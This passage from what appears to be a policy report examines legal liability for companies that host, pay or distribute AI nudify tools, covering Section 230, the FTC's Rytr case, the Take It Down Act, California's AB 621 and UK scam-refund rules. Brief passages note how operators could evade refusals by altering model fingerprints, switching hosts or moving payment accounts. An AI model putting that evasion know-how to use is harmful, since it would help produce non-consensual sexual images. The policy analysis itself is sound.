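Nobody has counted how many deployers use each arrangement. The people who make pictures on 4chan probably tend to use their own computers. According to Cui and colleagues, a popular image model needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have. A video model needs about 24, which is still beyond many users. Two guides shared on the board explain how to set up such models at home. The most active maker posted 780 of the 24,105 items, and no hosting company could have stopped that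 person if the model was running on their own computer.

Website operators are more likely to rent processors. The largest nudify site in ISD's survey has over 9 million visitors a month. If each makes one picture, and a picture takes one processor ten seconds, the site needs about 35 processors running day and night, and more at busy times. An operator who bought them would have to house them and connect them to the internet, and would then depend on other suppliers. Renting is easier and leaves nothing for the police to seize. A small site might need only two processors, so its operator could either buy or rent.

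If many of the sites use ready-made services, the companies running the models could screen requests as OpenAI and Anthropic do. However, the usual screening may not suit these tools. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, describe nearly 200 nudify programs built on independently developed open models. Standard safeguards look for forbidden words in a typed request, but users of these programs supply only a photograph, so a filter would have to examine the generated image.

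Some of these models are only useful for undressing people in pictures, so a company that lets customers upload their own models could refuse those files. It could compare each upload with fingerprints of known nudify models, as Anthropic does with child abuse images, though a small change to a model would give it a new fingerprint. A site refused by one company could upload the same file to another, probably within a day or two, so several companies would have to refuse it at about the same time. Operators could then rent bare processors instead, where the cloud company doesn't see the pictures.

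Investigators can't easily tell from a website which arrangement it uses, but its operator knows. Future settlements in cases like San Francisco's could require operators to disclose where they ran their models and whom they paid. A few dozen of these disclosures would be better evidence than anybody has now on whether it is worth putting pressure on the companies that host models.

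## Laws that make intermediaries act

A company that runs image models for its customers could refuse a file built to undress people, but in most places it loses nothing by accepting one. Kraakman asked when the law should penalize a company for failing to refuse. Legislators who decide to impose a penalty must also choose what triggers it, and they have five main options.

| Design | When the company is liable | What it has reason to do | Usual failure |
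|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Never, for what its customers publish | Whatever suits its business | It ignores complaints |
| Liability on knowledge | When it knew, or had reason to know, what a customer was doing | Drop known offenders | It avoids finding out |
| Liability after notice | When it fails to act within a set time after a complaint | Act on every complaint | It removes lawful material too |
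| General duty of care | When it fails to take reasonable precautions | Assess risks and follow official guidance | It ticks boxes |
| Liability for the loss | When its customers cause a loss, even if it was careful | Spend on prevention until more spending stops paying | It refuses whole groups of customers |

### Immunity

The US Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996 with Section 230. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that others provide, and it protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. A company can therefore screen its customers without becoming liable for the ones it misses, but it is also protected if it doesn't screen them.

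Section 230 protects online services even after someone complains to them. In 1995 someone posted adverts on AOL for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received a flood of abusive calls and sued AOL for being slow to remove the adverts after he reported them. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 1997. It reasoned that a company liable after every complaint would delete whatever anyone complained about. In 2007 the federal appeals court that covers California applied Section 230 to a web host and a payment company. A publisher of nude photographs had sued them under state law over their customers' websites.

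The immunity does not block federal criminal charges, and it covers only information provided by someone else, so a nudify site that makes the picture itself probably can't rely on it. Congress also narrowed it in 2018 for services that help sex traffickers. Craigslist, a classified adverts site, closed its entire American personals section within days of the Senate vote, before the president had signed the bill, even though most people used the section only to look for dates.

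### Liability on knowledge

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 templates, including ones for emails and song lyrics. One template turned a few keywords into a customer review, and subscribers could generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of breaking consumer protection law by giving others the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, without alleging that the company had misled anyone itself. The doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case against a clothing company whose false wool labels misled shoppers, although the shops knew the labels were false.

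The FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) gives the majority's reasoning. The tool often added specific details that the user had not typed, so a review copied without changes would almost certainly be false. Some subscribers also generated far more reviews than an honest shopper could need, including 24 who generated over 10,000 each. The majority also called the service unfair because it saw little or no legitimate use to offset the harm. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned it from selling any service for writing reviews.

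Two of the five commissioners voted against the case. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, pointed out that the complaint did not identify any published review, let alone a false one. A customer could use the tool to draft an honest review and correct the details. He argued that, on the majority's theory, anyone who makes pencils or printers also supplies the means of deception. He compared the case with the Supreme Court's 1984 refusal to hold Sony liable for video recorders that people could use to copy television programmes. He accepted that a supplier of a product with lawful uses can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will break the law with it. He added that he might have supported the case if the tool had no legitimate use.

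The other dissenter, Melissa Holyoak, objected to making new law through settlements. Companies that read a settlement may change their practices for fear of being the next target, although no judge has tested the legal theory behind it.

In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to look for past orders that held back AI. According to the FTC, Ferguson, by then chairman, and the only other commissioner set aside the order against Rytr, whose tool could be used to write fake reviews, by a 2–0 vote on 22 December. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* accepts the means-and-instrumentalities theory in at least three situations: when the supplier provides deceptive marketing material, when the product is inherently deceptive, or when the supplier knows or has reason to know that the customer will break the law. About half an hour after announcing the reversal, the agency announced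 warning letters to ten companies about fake reviews, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*.

It is hard to find an innocent explanation for how heavily the 24 busiest subscribers used Rytr, and the company's own records gave it some reason to suspect them. But the FTC could have traced a few of their reviews to a shop's website, and a case with even ten published fakes would have been much harder to dismiss.

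Under the 2025 order, a company that sells a general-purpose AI tool faces little legal risk until someone shows it what a particular customer is doing, which gives it a reason not to look. A model provider that reviews a random sample of accounts will learn things that a regulator can later use against it, while a rival that reviews none can say it didn't know. The words "reason to know" are meant to prevent this, but the regulator still has to prove what the company ought to have noticed.

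### Liability after notice

Once a company has been notified of harmful content, it can't argue that it didn't know about it. Under the Take It Down Act, a person whose intimate image appears on a platform without their consent can ask the platform to remove it. The platform then has 48 hours to take down the image and any duplicates, and each violation can cost it $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Act covers both real and AI-generated images, and applies to websites and apps that let users post.

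The FTC began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. It opened a website where people can report platforms that miss the deadline or have no process for removal requests (FTC, 2026). The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a tracking number so victims can follow it.

The FTC announced that in the same month it had sent warning letters to 12 nudify companies because they seemed to have no way for victims to request removal. The FTC noted in its template that the letters were not formal findings of a violation. The removal duty suits a social network much better than it suits these companies. A nudify site that displays its users' pictures in a public gallery would have to remove one on request, but many of the pictures go straight to the user, who can pass them around a school by phone. A site could add a removal form and answer every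 request on time while continuing to make pictures.

Social networks are more likely to remove too much. A platform that leaves up a picture it should have removed risks a fine, while the Act protects it if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The safest policy for the platform is therefore to remove anything that anyone reports. That is reasonable when the picture is a fake nude of a schoolgirl, but somebody could also use the process to remove a lawful photograph that embarrasses them.

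California has extended the notice design to companies that never display the pictures. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), known as AB 621, lets a person in a sexual deepfake sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" its creation and disclosure. Recklessness usually means ignoring a risk one is aware of, so it is easier to prove than knowledge. Chiu, the San Francisco city attorney, sponsored the bill, and the trade group TechNet opposed it, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records a civil liberties group's objections about free speech and platform liability.

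The notice procedure has three steps:

- The victim or a public prosecutor sends the company evidence that it is helping to keep a "deepfake pornography service" running.
- The company has 30 days to stop, unless a court gives it longer for the sake of a police investigation.
- If it does not stop, the court presumes that it broke the law, and the company has to prove otherwise.

A victim can recover between $1,500 and $50,000 without proving a financial loss, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. She can also claim the defendant's profits, punitive damages and her lawyers' fees. A prosecutor can seek $25,000 per violation without proving that anyone suffered harm. Chiu mentioned this amount in his letters to Apple and Google.

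These sums easily outweigh what a small customer is worth to its suppliers. Suppose a host earns $300 a year from a site and thinks there is a 5% chance that a notice about it is right. If a prosecutor sued every time, keeping the site would cost the host $1,250 on average, so it would drop a customer that is 95% likely to be innocent. AB 621 reduces this risk by requiring evidence and by letting only victims and prosecutors send notices that trigger the presumption, but it does not require the company to tell the customer or consider a reply.

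Thirty days is also long enough for an evasive deployer to prepare. The AI service that would lose $14,500 if its payment account closed without warning would lose nearly all of that during the 14 days it needed to find another account. If the payment company passes on the complaint the day it arrives, the operator can open a new account in time and lose only the $500 set-up cost. Investigators can avoid this by sending notices to all of a site's suppliers at once and asking them not to warn the customer.

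The law also has two gaps. First, it defines a deepfake pornography service as one whose "primary purpose" is making such images, so a general photo editor that will undress people on request falls outside the presumption. The apps in Chiu's letters were marketed mainly for swapping faces, so the stores could argue that they fall outside it too. Second, the law exempts any conduct that Section 230 protects. A host or payment company will cite the 2007 appeals court decision, and a prosecutor will reply that providing a card account is not publishing. A California court will probably have to settle this before anyone knows how many suppliers the law reaches.

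### British and European rules on nudify tools

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 comes closest to a general duty of care. Websites where users share material must assess the risk that they will carry illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A company that follows Ofcom's codes of practice counts as having met its duty. This gives a small forum a clear list to work through, but it lets a large platform do nothing about a danger it knows of if the codes don't mention it.

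The Act fits nudify tools badly because a tool that produces a picture for one user is not a place where users share material. Ofcom has instead used the Act's rule on pornography sites, and in November 2025 it fined the operator of a nudify site £50,000 for having no proper age checks. That rule protects children who might visit the site, not the people in the photographs. Ofcom's stronger power against evasive sites is to ask a court to order payment companies, advertising services, search engines and internet providers to stop dealing with a site that breaks the Act, wherever the operator lives.

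Since February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. In its Crime and Policing Bill, the government also proposed an offence of making or supplying nudify tools. Both offences target the people who make the images or tools, so police still have to find those people.

The EU's ban on nudify tools, which applies from 2 December 2026, likewise targets the tools' makers and users. The EU's Digital Services Act covers hosts, protecting them until they know they are storing something illegal. A sufficiently detailed notice counts as knowledge. The host must then act promptly and, unlike a company that receives an AB 621 notice, must give the affected customer its reasons. The ban should make complaints about nudify tools easier to write and harder to reject. The Digital Services Act does not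 cover payment companies.

### Making the intermediary pay for the loss

British banks face the strictest rules. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer, perhaps by phoning in a clone of their daughter's voice. Until October 2024, refunds depended mainly on a voluntary code. In 2023, members of the code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, and other firms refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the Payment Systems Regulator.

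The victim's bank must now refund up to £85,000, normally within five business days, and the bank that received the money must pay half. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse to refund a customer who was careless, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their judgement.

The scammer was the receiving bank's customer, but before the change that bank rarely paid anything. Suppose a small payment firm opens 1,000 accounts, and scammers use ten of them to collect £5,000 each. The firm's half of the refunds is £25,000, so checks that stopped all ten would be worth up to £25 per applicant. If five of the scammers are among 100 applicants who have just moved to Britain, that group costs the firm an average of £125 per applicant. If the firm earns less than that from an account and can't tell which applicants are scammers, it will do better to refuse all 100, including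 the 95 honest ones.

Frontier compared April to December 2023 with the first year of the rule and dated each scam by when the victim paid. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, dates scams by when the bank closed the claim, and its figures indicate the opposite.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of scam payments (Frontier) | 2023 level | 21% lower, or £73 million a year |
| Scam payments a month (Frontier) | About 40,000 | About 35,000 |
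| Share of lost money refunded (Frontier) | 54% | 65% |
| Value of scams in closed claims (UK Finance) | 2024 level | 19% higher in 2025 |

Much of the contradiction comes from timing. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 concerned payments from before the rule. UK Finance's figures also include business and international payments, which the rule does not cover. But Frontier, to compare like with like, measured the value only of scams that victims reported within six months, so it cannot show whether scams that take longer to report have fallen.

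The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the fall to the policy. Frontier is more cautious, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. It notes that scams fell most at the firms with the highest rates beforehand, which fits the theory, but firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway. Frontier's interviews are better evidence. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code said the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It then added software to spot suspicious payments and the ability to hold them, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

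Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of their money in the 18 months to March 2026, and compares this with UK Finance's 61% for 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the 88% leaves out payments that the rule does not cover, while the 61% includes them. Frontier's figures, which rise from 54% to 65%, give a fairer comparison.

The rule cost the industry an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and administration. Subtracting that from the £73 million fall in losses leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. But some scammers moved elsewhere, and losses to international scams, which the rule does not cover, rose by £39 million a year. If the rule caused all of that rise, Frontier estimates that the net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, even after adding £18 million for a possible fall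 in slow scams. Frontier still thinks the true benefit is positive, since scams would probably have grown without the rule.

Two predicted side effects have not appeared on a large scale. Banks now interrupt or question more payments, but Frontier found little evidence of serious harm to honest customers. The regulator saw no sign that the promise of a refund had made people reckless, which is unsurprising since only 24% of consumers knew about it.

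UK Finance complains that only banks pay, although most scams begin online or by phone. This is the main weakness of the British design, because a social network that carries a scammer's advert pays none of the refund. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish figures on which platforms scammers use, and to consult on changes to the rule in December 2026 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

Requiring banks to refund victims works well for AI scams because the bank owes the refund whether or not anyone can prove that the voice on the call was synthetic. The same approach would be much harder to apply to nudify tools. A scam victim's bank statement shows the amount lost and the receiving account, but a woman depicted in a fake nude has no payment for a bank to refund. Fixed damages like AB 621's can set an amount for the harm, but she still has to identify the supplier.

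### What American legislation reaches

Most American laws on sexual deepfakes do not deal with intermediaries. Ding and colleagues read the Take It Down Act and 63 laws from 44 states, and matched them to their eleven kinds of technology. The great majority of the state laws punish individuals who make, request or share the images, and only five explicitly address companies or their tools.

| Law | Whom it addresses |
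|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (federal) | Platforms where people post images |
| California SB 981 | Social media platforms, which must let users report images |
| New York A8808 | Websites, which a court can order to remove images |
| Tennessee H0769 | People who make, distribute or possess tools designed to produce the images |
| Arkansas HB1529 | Providers and developers of image generators used to make the images |
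| Texas SB 441 | People who make the images, with an exception for some AI providers |
| Minnesota HF 1606, passed in May 2026 after the main count | Owners of websites and apps that let users nudify a picture |

Tennessee's law depends on what a tool was designed for, and Arkansas's on what somebody did with it. A nudify app that nobody has used yet could therefore be illegal in Tennessee but not in Arkansas. A general image editor is more exposed to liability in Arkansas, where the attorney general can sue if it lacked reasonable safeguards and someone used it to make a deepfake.

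Ding and colleagues read these laws as reaching three of the eleven kinds of technology: the models, the apps and websites built on them, and the platforms that carry the pictures. None is written for search engines, advertising platforms, app stores, model-sharing sites, hosts or payment companies. In August 2025, 47 attorneys general wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo about search results that led people to nudify tools, but the letter does not oblige the companies to change those results.

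AB 621 is missing from their table, perhaps because it amended an older California statute instead of creating a new one. It is the only law that could apply to hosts, payment companies and app stores, but only in California and as far as Section 230 allows.
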